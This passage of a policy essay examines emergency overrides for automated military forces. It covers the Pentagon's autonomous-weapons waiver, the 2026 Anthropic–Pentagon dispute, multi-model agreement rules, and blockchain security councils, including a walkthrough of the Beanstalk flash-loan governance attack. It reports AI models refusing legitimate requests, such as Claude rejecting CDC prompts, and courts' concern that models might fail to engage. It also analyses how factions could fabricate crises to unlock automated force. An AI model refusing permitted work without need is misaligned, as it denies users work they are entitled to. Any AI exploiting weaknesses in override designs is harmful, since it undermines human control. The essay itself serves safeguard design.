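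The directive does not define "urgent military need", and it doesn't require anyone outside the department to confirm the need before a waiver takes effect. The department's second most senior official therefore decides whether the condition is met, almost entirely by judgement. A faction with that official's support could call a real but limited threat urgent, and would not need to forge anything.

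The waiver lets a weapon enter service, but it is not an order to fire the weapon or send it into a city. Its effects could still outlast the emergency, because a military may keep a weapon it fielded in a hurry. A faction could use one crisis to acquire weapons that senior officials had never reviewed, and a later crisis to deploy them.

### A revision ordered in 2026

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language copy of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in September. No revised directive from 2025 or 2026 is publicly known, so the 2023 version probably still applies.

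Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more modest update, reasoning that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters as much as the waiver, because a weapon outside it avoids senior review without needing an emergency waiver.

The military's doctrine on choosing targets, revised without announcement in April 2026, already anticipates more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another copy of the Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical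 operational decisions. That describes current practice, which is easier to change than a law.

The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

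Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones makes approval easier without waiving anything. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If a request gets no answer within 30 days, the person who made it must notify Hegseth's office.

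The memo leaves the rules on using these defences unchanged, and drones are a real danger that can justify haste. If an official doesn't answer, the request goes to somebody more senior, which is sensible because silence then counts as neither approval nor refusal. However, an official who has to justify every refusal may find it easier to approve. An agreement rule could avoid that pressure by requiring the same written justification for approvals and refusals.

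### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, were in dispute over who may refuse a military use of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

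Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits beyond those in the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

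The two sides also disagreed about what would happen in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that officials who needed an exception to one of the two limits would have to call the company in real time. If a missile were already in the air, such a call could easily take too long.

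Amodei says the limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits. She said Michael's claim referred to an offer by Anthropic to allow exceptions. Both accounts could be partly right, since a commander who needs an exception at once may see as a veto what the company sees as flexibility.

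On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The law Hegseth cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Officials had traditionally applied the label to foreign adversaries.

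### Two courts and a model that might refuse

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair procedure, and had no reasonable basis for the designation she was reviewing. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

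The rulings give very different impressions of Anthropic's power over its models. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. But the D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down during operations.

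These findings are compatible, because a company that cannot access a model after delivery can still train it beforehand to refuse certain requests. Refusals had already caused trouble in civilian work in 2025, when an ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and that the government had not explained why these tests would miss hidden problems. However, tests cover only the situations that testers think to try, so an unexpected refusal might first appear during a real attack.

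An agreement rule works only if the models can refuse, since a model that could never refuse would add nothing to a vote. Refusal is also the behaviour that worried the D.C. Circuit majority. The Pentagon would probably object to letting any one of three models stop an operation, and it might insist on a broad override for the same reason.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not intended it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

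On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

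### Several suppliers are not several votes

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, according to a press account quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most points but wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier.

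A government with several suppliers can therefore appear to have an agreement rule when it has almost the opposite. If it may use any one of three models, it needs only one to comply. When one model refuses, the government can take the request to the next supplier, whereas under an agreement rule that refusal would block the action.

If three models each wrongly approve one request in ten and their errors are unrelated, all three wrongly approve the same request 0.1 percent of the time. If officials can instead choose whichever model approves, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), about 270 times as high. Adding a fourth model lowers the chance that all approve to 0.01 percent but raises the chance that at least one does to 34 percent. Shared errors would narrow the gap, but extra suppliers would still not protect against an official who can choose among them.

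Buying from several companies also protects the military against a single company's outage or bankruptcy, and makes it harder for one company to hide the same secret loyalty in every system. But it doesn't give any supplier the power to stop an unlawful operation.

A real agreement rule could also be undermined if a minister can replace a panel model that refuses with a more compliant one, since he could then get a unanimous vote without activating the override. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic took effect immediately, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the national security reasons for it. The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation during the case, partly because it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during "an active military conflict". A manufactured war could make judges similarly reluctant.

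An agreement rule would therefore have to control who can change the panel as well as how it votes. It could delay the replacement of any model for several months unless an outside body approves it. If a model developed a dangerous fault, the government could suspend it at once, but the other models could not approve deployments at home on their own until the outside body had confirmed the fault. The force would be less able to act during the suspension, so its designers might still want a narrow override for defence against a direct attack.

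### Putting the rules into law

Forethought's 2026 list *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that the Pentagon could rescind its autonomous-weapons directive at any time. It recommends that legislatures set rules for military AI, and suggests attaching them to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. Its proposals for autonomous weapons include authorisation by several parties, geofencing and a limit on how much autonomous force one person can command.

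Requiring authorisation from several parties would stop an official from acting alone, but it would give little protection against a false report that all the parties believed. Geofenced machines are built not to operate outside a permitted area, so a geofence around a foreign battlefield would keep weapons out of the capital however convincing the crisis was. But if the machines relied on satellite navigation, spoofing could give them a false location, and a government might demand an exception for a real invasion.

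Limiting how much of the force any one person can command would reduce the damage even when a false crisis has deceived everybody. Davidson suggested that a plotter might need to control only about 10 percent of an automated military, so the limit would have to be well below that. It would also have to stop several commanders from handing their machines to one person during an emergency.

Forethought also proposes keeping full logs of the government's use of AI and automatically reporting suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. These reports could reach a committee before a commander chose to disclose anything, provided the faction had not cut the connection. Another proposal would require AI systems in government to follow the law even when their instructions conflict with it, but it is unsettled which laws they should follow and how they should interpret them.

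The main objection is that such rules could slow a country's defence. Forethought concedes that some of its proposals may delay the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy achieves little if the democracy then loses to a foreign rival. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce military capability only slightly.

In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre argues that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change are slowing the American military's adoption of AI, rather than policies or ethical worries. He also argues that rules help weapons work as intended. In 2003 the Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, even though people were in the loop both times. After the second incident the military effectively stopped using the system for the rest of the invasion of Iraq, so it lost a defence as well as the aircraft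 because the weapon was unreliable.

Scharre's argument about adoption does not settle whether a second approval would take too long once an attack had begun. That depends on the task. A ship may have seconds to shoot down a missile, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts some defences of that kind from senior review. Sending armed machines to surround a legislature is rarely so urgent. A statute could let machines intercept incoming missiles and drones without a vote, but require several approvals before they operate against people inside the country. Under such a statute, a faction that faked a missile attack would activate only the interceptors.

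## Blockchains: overrides that software enforces

The Pentagon can waive parts of its autonomous-weapons policy because people apply it, whereas on a blockchain, software applies the rules, including those about who may override them. A blockchain is a record kept jointly by many computers, which check every change so that no single owner can alter it. Ethereum, one of the largest, also stores programs called smart contracts, which hold digital money and move it only as their code allows.

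Many networks built on Ethereum give a named group of people an emergency override, and their designers have worked out how to combine it with agreement among several independently built programs. Thieves have strong reasons to look for weaknesses in these rules, and records of their attacks are public.

### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Beanstalk was a smart contract that issued a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited money received votes on changes to the contract. According to the security company Halborn, an emergency procedure let a two-thirds vote put a change into effect after 24 hours, without the standard process.

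On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this procedure to empty Beanstalk. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* describes how the attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the deposits, waited out the 24 hours, and then took out flash loans, including about $350 million in one currency. If a borrower doesn't repay a flash loan within the same transaction, the network cancels the transaction, so lenders can safely offer huge sums to strangers. The attacker deposited the borrowed money to briefly gain more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, and repaid the loans.

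CertiK puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, reports that the attacker stole about $77 million in user assets other than Beanstalk's tokens. The $182 million figure probably includes those tokens.

The Paypers reported that the project's leaders blamed the program's vote-counting method, which was not "flash loan resistant". Beanstalk had hired Omniscia to audit its code, but Omniscia said the code in use differed from the code it had reviewed. The developers disputed this, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

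There was no emergency at Beanstalk, and the attacker did not have to fake one, because the program checked what share of the votes supported the proposal but not whether anything had gone wrong. Counting only votes held before the proposal appeared would have stopped the flash loan attack, but someone rich enough to buy two-thirds of the votes could still have used the emergency procedure without an emergency.

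An override for an automated force would have the same weakness if it took effect whenever two-thirds of a group of ministers signed a message. A faction that stole or extorted enough signing keys for a few minutes could trigger it without manufacturing a crisis. Beanstalk's 24-hour delay did not help, because a delay protects only if somebody notices the danger and can stop it.

### Rollups and their security councils

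Ethereum can process only a limited number of transactions, so other networks, called rollups, process transactions separately and regularly post a summary of the results to Ethereum. *Value Secured*, a page from L2BEAT, an organisation that monitors rollups, lists about $31 billion in rollups on 30 March 2026, half of it on Arbitrum One.

A false summary could assign one person's money to another, so each rollup needs a proof system to check its summaries. Some use validity proofs, which show mathematically that the network calculated the results correctly. Others use fraud proofs, where Ethereum accepts a summary unless somebody shows that it is wrong within a challenge period, usually at least seven days.

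Proof systems are complicated programs, and a bug in one could let a thief take everything. Most rollups therefore have a security council, a group of people who can overrule the proof system if enough of them sign. L2BEAT sorts rollups into three stages according to how much power people keep. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, first proposed the stages, and he describes them in terms of the council in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025).

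- At Stage 0, a simple majority of the council can overrule the proof system.
- At Stage 1, at least 75 percent of the council must agree, and enough members to block a decision must come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup.
- At Stage 2, the council can act only on a provable bug.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires a Stage 1 council to have at least eight members. If several signing keys belong to one organisation, L2BEAT counts them as one member. An agreement rule would need a similar check on where its AI models came from.

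At Stage 2, users must have at least 30 days to withdraw their money before an unwanted change takes effect. The council may skip this wait only to correct an error that software on the blockchain has detected. L2BEAT gives the example of Polygon zkEVM, a rollup whose contracts enter an emergency mode if somebody submits two different valid proofs for the same transactions.

### Why a contradiction is hard to fake

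Suppose an account holds 10 coins and pays out 3. Ethereum records the payment, and nobody can quietly change the record later. The only correct balance is now 7. A program called a verifier checks any proof of the new balance, and should reject a proof that the balance is 700.

Suppose somebody submits one proof that the balance is 7 and another that it is 700, and the verifier accepts both. At least one accepted proof is false, so the proof system has a bug. Another program can detect the contradiction by comparing the two balances, and then give the council its emergency powers.

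Anyone who wants to trigger the override has to make the verifier accept a false proof. If they succeed, the bug and the emergency are both real. Nobody can trigger the override by deceiving people, because it doesn't depend on a witness, a sensor or an official's report.

An attacker who finds a bug can still choose when to reveal it, much as a faction can choose when to provoke an opponent. Choosing the timing gains the attacker little if the rollup has only one proof system, because they could use the bug to steal directly. If two systems must agree, the attacker would also need the council to side with the false result. Buterin's Stage 2 rule limits that danger by restricting the council to the answers already proposed. A corrupt council could pick 700 over 7, but it could not empty an account that neither answer changed.

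Buterin's *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels* (2022) also suggested giving the council temporary control if nobody had submitted a valid proof for seven days. The absence of a proof is weaker evidence than a contradiction, but if anyone may submit proofs, a saboteur would have to stop everyone from submitting a valid one for a week to trigger this override.

### When several programs share a bug

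The council can intervene only when the programs contradict each other, so it has no power to act if two programs share a bug and both report 700. Buterin raised this problem in *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* (2025), warning that proof systems based on validity proofs still had many bugs and shared much of their code.

Buterin proposed checking each result with a validity proof, a fraud-proof system, and a computer chip with a protected area that runs the calculation and certifies the result. If the validity proof and the chip both confirm the result, it becomes final at once. If only one does, the result must wait seven days and survive the fraud-proof challenge. Buterin thought one attacker was much less likely to find bugs in both a validity-proof system and a fraud-proof system than in two validity-proof systems, because the two methods are so different.

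The same reasoning led the United States to use both satellites and radars to detect missiles. Three language models trained on similar text are more like three validity-proof systems with shared code. Buterin's design also handles disagreement by waiting for a slower check, and a force defending a city may not have time to wait.

### The price of a narrow trigger

A narrow trigger makes it harder for a council to abuse its power quickly, but it can also leave people helpless in a real emergency. When a commenter on Buterin's 2022 proposal asked what would happen if a bug threatened to drain a rollup within days, Buterin replied, "Then we're screwed, and that is a risk that we have to take."

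Buterin later used a simple model to estimate when that risk is worth taking. Each council member has an independent 10 percent chance of being "broken", which covers lost keys, hacking and dishonesty. At Stage 0 the council needs four votes out of seven, and at Stage 1 it needs six out of eight. The model's Stage 2 rollup has only one proof system and no way to detect a contradiction, so the council plays no part. If *p* is the probability that the proof system fails, the probabilities that the whole rollup fails are

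Stage 0: 0.27 percent, whatever *p* is

Stage 1: 0.038 × *p* + 0.000023

Stage 2: *p*.

The first term for Stage 1 covers cases where the proof system fails and too many members are broken to correct it. The second covers cases where six or more broken members impose a false result themselves. The formulas give these failure rates:

| Proof system fails | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
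| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

Under these assumptions, Stage 2 is safest only if the proof system fails in fewer than about 1 in 41,000 cases. Language models make mistakes far more often than that, which is a reason to keep a broad human override rather than rely on an agreement rule.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that council members fail independently. Buterin acknowledges that they might collude, or that someone might coerce or hack them all in the same way. If there is also a 1 percent chance that a faction controls the entire council, Stage 2 becomes safer than Stage 1 once the proof system fails less than about 1 percent of the time. A government that feared a coup more than a malfunction would therefore have a much stronger case for a narrow trigger.

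Buterin also suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals for a week or two, which would give the others time to sign a correction. One person could then pause the system, but changing a result would still take six. Pausing an automated force is riskier than pausing withdrawals, because an attacker might want the force to do nothing.

### Few networks have given up the broader override

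Very few rollups have reached Stage 2. BlockEden.xyz's *Only 2 Out of 50+ L2s Hit Stage 2 Decentralization* counted two among more than 50 major networks in early 2026, but BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain services, and its count is less authoritative than one from L2BEAT would be. *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* (Seidl, 2026) gives no exact number but reports that only a handful had reached Stage 1 by May and very few had reached Stage 2.

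Some projects have said they may never go beyond Stage 1, partly out of technical caution and partly because regulators or customers require them to keep ultimate control, according to a post by Buterin reported in CryptoPotato's *Why Vitalik Buterin Says L2s Aren't Scaling Ethereum Anymore*. Governments would probably be at least as reluctant to give up ultimate control of an armed force.

The stages measure how much users have to trust particular people, not how likely the code is to fail, so a rollup can reach Stage 2 and still be unsafe. L2BEAT's explainer, also called *The Stages Framework* (2025), warns that a team could easily launch a Stage 2 project with an experimental proof system that nobody has properly checked.

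### Arbitrum's council freezes stolen money

Arbitrum's security council used its broader powers in April 2026, after a thief stole assets from KelpDAO, a financial project on Ethereum. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) announced that the council had frozen about 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, held by the thief on Arbitrum One. The council changed a contract so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name, moved the ether out of the thief's reach, and then restored the original contract. Releasing the ether would require a further decision by Arbitrum's governance.

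Holders of Arbitrum's token elect the council's 12 members. Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, said "the default was do nothing" until somebody found a way to act without affecting other users, according to Parameter. Within hours of the freeze, the thief began trying to move the rest of the stolen assets.

Most people who replied to the announcement approved of the freeze, but several worried about the precedent. One pointed out that nine members could use the same method to impersonate other users. Others objected that Arbitrum had published no criteria for using the power, and asked who could request such an action and whether outside authorities had been involved.

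The theft was a real emergency, but the announcement reported no contradiction in Arbitrum's proof system. The thief's transactions could be valid under the network's rules even though the money was stolen. A council limited to provable bugs would have had to leave the money where it was. The actual council could respond only because its broader power let members decide for themselves what counted as an emergency.

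The freeze also led to a new claim on the ether, which the software could not resolve because it controlled only who could move the ether. Lawyers for people with a 2015 court judgment against North Korea treated the ether as North Korean property, and in early May ForkLog reported that a court order would complicate its return.

The council acted again in May to repair a contract in Arbitrum's governance system. Arbitrum Foundation's second *Security Council Emergency Action* notice (2026) stated that no funds had been at risk. The council made the repair more than 66 hours after the foundation alerted it, so emergency powers can also be used for problems that allow days of review.

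### An attack is not a contradiction

A blockchain can prove that two results conflict because it holds both results and the transactions that produced them. It has no comparable record of who fired the first shot in a city. If officials report an uprising and a camera shows a quiet street, the report may still be true, because the fighting may be somewhere else.

Disagreement between AI models is also weaker evidence of a fault than disagreement between proof systems. Two programs that add up the same payments should always get the same answer, but two careful judges can disagree about whether a riot justifies sending in armed machines. Limiting a council to the answers the models had proposed wouldn't help much either, because if one model approved a deployment and another refused, those answers would already cover everything the council might want to do.

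A provable trigger could still work for faults in the agreement rule's own equipment. Suppose engineers fixed a model's settings so that identical requests always produced identical answers, and the model signed each answer. A signed "approve" and a signed "refuse" for the same request would then prove that something had gone wrong with the model or its key. The override could replace that model, while the weapons stayed locked until the repaired panel voted.

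Even that protection would be weaker than a blockchain's. Ether exists only as an entry in a record that many independent computers keep, so a thief who alters one copy gains nothing. A robot is a physical object, so someone who controls its depot may be able to remove the lock. Stage 2 also gives rollup users 30 days to withdraw their money if they distrust a change, while people in a city surrounded by armed machines may have no way to leave.

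## Which trigger conditions resist fabrication

Two conflicting proofs can trigger a blockchain's emergency override without anyone having to vouch for the emergency. An attack on a city produces no such contradiction, so the designers of an automated security force would have to rely on conditions that are easier to fabricate. Past false crises give some idea of how those conditions fail.

### The cases side by side

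In this table, the certifier is whoever decided in practice whether the condition held. Some of the cases had no formal trigger.

| Case | Trigger condition | Certifier | Who stood to gain | What was false | What exposed it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukden, 1931 | Chinese attack on a railway | Officers guarding the railway | The same officers | Who caused the explosion | An outside commission rejected the self-defence claim after almost a year |
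| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Attack on American ships | Defense secretary and president | The president | The attack itself | A historian's study of the intercepts, public after 41 years |
| Nuclear alarms, 1979, 1980 and 1983 | Missile launch | Duty officers | Nobody | The missiles | Other sensors, within minutes |
| Warships off Sevastopol, 2021 | None | Anyone reading a public map | Unknown | Two ships' positions | A live harbour webcam, at once for anyone who looked |
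| Beanstalk, 2022 | Two-thirds vote | A program | The attacker | Nothing, since nobody claimed an emergency | The theft itself |
| Pentagon picture, 2023 | None | Individual investors | Unknown | The explosion | Local authorities, within 20 minutes |
| South Korea, 2024 | War or a comparable emergency | The president | The president | The claim that political disputes were comparable to war | Legislators voted to end it within hours; a court established the drones' purpose after 18 months |
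| Los Angeles, 2025 | Rebellion, or inability to enforce the law | The president | The president | The claim that real disorder was a rebellion | An appeals court rejected it after 16 months |
| Lancaster bridge, 2025 | Reported damage | The railway's staff | Unknown | The damage | An inspection, in about an hour and a half |

In the false alarms that people corrected within minutes, the certifiers gained nothing from the alarm and could consult a sensor or witness that did not depend on the source of the false report. At Mukden and in Seoul, the people who certified the emergency stood to gain from it and controlled much of the evidence. The Gulf of Tonkin fits this pattern less well. Before the aircraft struck, McNamara wanted to know what had happened, but he relied on one agency's translation.

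The table omits any false crisis that nobody has exposed, so it cannot show how often fabrication succeeds. Most of the quick corrections also involve accidents and hoaxes that nobody in authority wanted to defend.

The South Korean legislators acted quickly because they could see, without knowing about the drones, that a quarrel over budgets and impeachments was unlike a war. A confirming body can sometimes reject an emergency just by comparing the official claim with the trigger condition, which takes much less time than an investigation.

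### Six conditions against four kinds of false crisis

A trigger condition can be a fact about the world, such as an explosion, or a step that someone must complete, such as showing a judge the raw data. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases, not measurements.

| Condition | Forged data | Staged incident | Provoked incident | Exaggerated threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate physical channels outside the faction's control | Strong | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
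| A certifier who gains no power | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Inquiry into one's own side's prior conduct | Weak | Moderate | Strong, if records survive | Weak |
| Raw data and dissent shown to the confirming body | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Provable contradiction | Strong | Weak | Does not apply | Strong |
| Large physical effects | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |

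A forger has to deceive every separate channel, unless the channels share a computer he can corrupt instead. Who owns the channels matters as much as how many there are, so at least one should belong to somebody outside the force, such as a foreign satellite operator. Separate channels can also show that a reported column of tanks is two trucks, but not whether a riot amounts to a rebellion. They are little help when the damage is real but the wrong party is blamed.

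Someone who certifies an emergency but gains no power from it has less reason to believe a convenient story. The Roman Republic also gave the certifier a reason to refuse. Ackerman (2004) explains in *The Emergency Constitution* that in a crisis the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself. The consuls would lose power by agreeing, so they had every incentive to resist unless the danger was real.

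Ackerman thinks this is impractical today, because a country would have to replace its most experienced leader just as a crisis began. A narrower version might work for an automated force. A defence minister who certified an emergency could keep the ministry but hand command of the machines to an officer whom the legislature had chosen in advance. But the minister could still certify a false crisis if that officer belonged to the same faction. Even an honest certifier would confirm a provoked attack, because the attack would be real.

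Of the six conditions, only an inquiry into the country's own conduct directly targets provocation. Before releasing the force for anything beyond immediate defence, the certifier would examine what the country's own forces had recently done to the supposed attacker. A 90-day window would have covered the South Korean drone flights, which began two months before martial law, and the commando raids days before the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

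The faction may have destroyed the records, or arranged the provocation through people who kept none. Governments also run secret operations for legitimate reasons, so a certifier who found one could not conclude that it was meant to start a war. And a foreign enemy could exploit the rule if any recent patrol or raid prevented the country from defending itself. The inquiry should therefore restrict only additional powers, such as deploying machines at home, and leave troops free to return fire.

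Showing the certifier raw data and dissent helps most against exaggeration, because the faction can often exaggerate a crisis just by leaving things out. The Gulf of Tonkin chronology used six of the 59 relevant reports. In South Korea, the Joint Chiefs had objected to the drone flights, and a certifier who heard those objections would at least have known what to ask. Officers could send their dissent straight to the certifier so a minister could not rewrite it first. The certifier would also need a complete list of the reports, kept outside the force, to know what was missing.

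The ratings for provable contradictions apply only to faults in the agreement rule's equipment, such as a model that has signed two opposite answers to one request. A faction would struggle to forge the two signatures or exaggerate the conflict between them, but someone who stole the model's key could use it to sign opposite answers. This risk is another reason to keep the weapons locked while engineers replace the model.

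### Why a casualty threshold is dangerous

Large physical effects are hard to fake, which is why the Soviet Perimeter system required evidence of nuclear explosions. A designer might likewise allow the override only after an attack had killed at least 50 people, so that a forged video or a small explosive charge on a railway would not be enough to trigger it.

But a faction determined to trigger that override would have a reason to kill 50 people. Suppose ten factions would each have staged an attack that hurt nobody. The threshold might deter nine of them but lead the tenth to commit a massacre instead.

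The faction might not even have to kill anyone itself. It could ignore a warning, move guards away from a building that terrorists were planning to attack, or leave troops exposed after provoking an enemy. Investigators might never be able to tell this apart from incompetence. An honest government would also have to wait for deaths before it could use the full force.

Measuring damage to property instead of deaths would reduce this danger but not remove it, because any rule that gives a leader more power after a worse attack rewards worse attacks. Under a safer rule, greater damage would release more rescue equipment and missile interceptors, but no more machines to patrol streets or detain people. A faction that wanted to control the government would then gain little from increasing the damage.

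### What a stricter trigger costs

A stricter trigger prevents false activations but also misses some real emergencies. Suppose a country faces 0.02 real emergencies a year, or one every 50 years. Its override recognises 90 percent of them. It also opens 0.01 times a year by accident and 0.03 times because of a manufactured crisis. The share of activations that are genuine is

genuine share = (*R* × *d*) / (*R* × *d* + *A* + *M*),

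where *R* is the rate of real emergencies, *d* is the share the override recognises, and *A* and *M* are the rates of accidental and manufactured activations. Here that gives 0.018 / 0.058, or 31 percent. More than two activations in three are false, although the override recognises nearly every real emergency.

Suppose a stricter trigger detects only 80 percent of real emergencies but cuts accidental activations to 0.001 a year and manufactured ones to 0.005.

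| Per year | Looser trigger | Stricter trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies recognised | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Accidental activations | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Manufactured activations | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Share of activations that are genuine | 31% | 73% |
| Real emergencies missed | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The stricter trigger cuts false activations from one every 25 years to about one every 167, which more than doubles the share of activations that respond to real emergencies. It also doubles the rate of missed emergencies, from one every 500 years to one every 250.

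Each year, the stricter trigger prevents 0.034 false activations but misses 0.002 more real emergencies, a ratio of 17 to 1. It is therefore the better choice unless missing an emergency does more than 17 times as much harm as a false activation. If a false activation could end democratic government, few missed emergencies would be that much worse. A country that might lose a war within hours, however, could prefer the looser trigger.

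The stricter trigger would do less good if factions manufactured no crises or learned to satisfy it. In the first case, it would prevent only 4.5 accidental activations for each extra emergency it missed. In the second, if manufactured activations fell only to 0.02 a year, 43 percent of activations would be genuine, and the trigger would prevent 9.5 false activations for each extra emergency it missed. All of these rates are invented, and no country has enough experience with automated forces to estimate them.

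### The Reichstag fire

Even if a trigger never responded to a false event, a faction could still exploit a real one that set it off. On 27 February 1933, soon after Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany, a fire gutted the Reichstag, the parliament building in Berlin. The Nazis blamed communists and used the fire to justify an emergency decree. *Finding the Truth in Two Germanys*, a student essay (Tambanua, 2019), recounts that Hitler pleaded with President Paul von Hindenburg to use Article 48 of the constitution, which allowed the president to suspend civil liberties in an emergency. The arrests that followed crippled the communists' campaign for the 5 March election.

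Historians still disagree about who set the Reichstag fire. A court convicted Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch communist, and acquitted four other defendants. Richard Evans, in a passage quoted by History News Network, calls the argument that van der Lubbe acted alone "overwhelming". Benjamin Hett, whose book is discussed in Smithsonian Magazine's *The True Story of the Reichstag Fire*, argues that one man would not have had enough time inside the building to start such a large fire. DW reported that a 1955 affidavit by a former member of the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force, cast more doubt on the official account.

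If the Nazis helped to start the Reichstag fire, they staged the incident. If van der Lubbe acted alone, they exaggerated one man's crime into a national emergency. The building burned in either case, and any sensor that had not been tampered with would have confirmed it. Scholars have not settled whether the Nazis were involved in more than 90 years, so a certifier could hardly have done so before Hindenburg signed the decree the next day.

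A certifier could still have asked what the fire justified. An arson attack on a public building is a good reason to guard other public buildings and look for accomplices, but not to suspend civil liberties throughout a country during an election campaign. Article 48 also allowed the Reichstag to revoke emergency measures, but that safeguard offered little protection once the government could arrest its opponents in parliament.

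### Limits that work when the trigger fails

Some limits reduce the harm of a false activation even when everyone believes the crisis is real. The most direct is to confine the override to protective actions. Machines could intercept missiles and drones, guard power stations or help people leave a dangerous area, but they would still need the normal approvals to arrest officials or enter a courthouse, broadcaster or legislature. The League of Nations committee similarly distinguished defending a railway from conquering the towns along it. Roman dictators had broad powers to suppress domestic unrest and repel foreign attacks, but Ackerman notes that they could not launch offensive wars and depended on the Senate for money.

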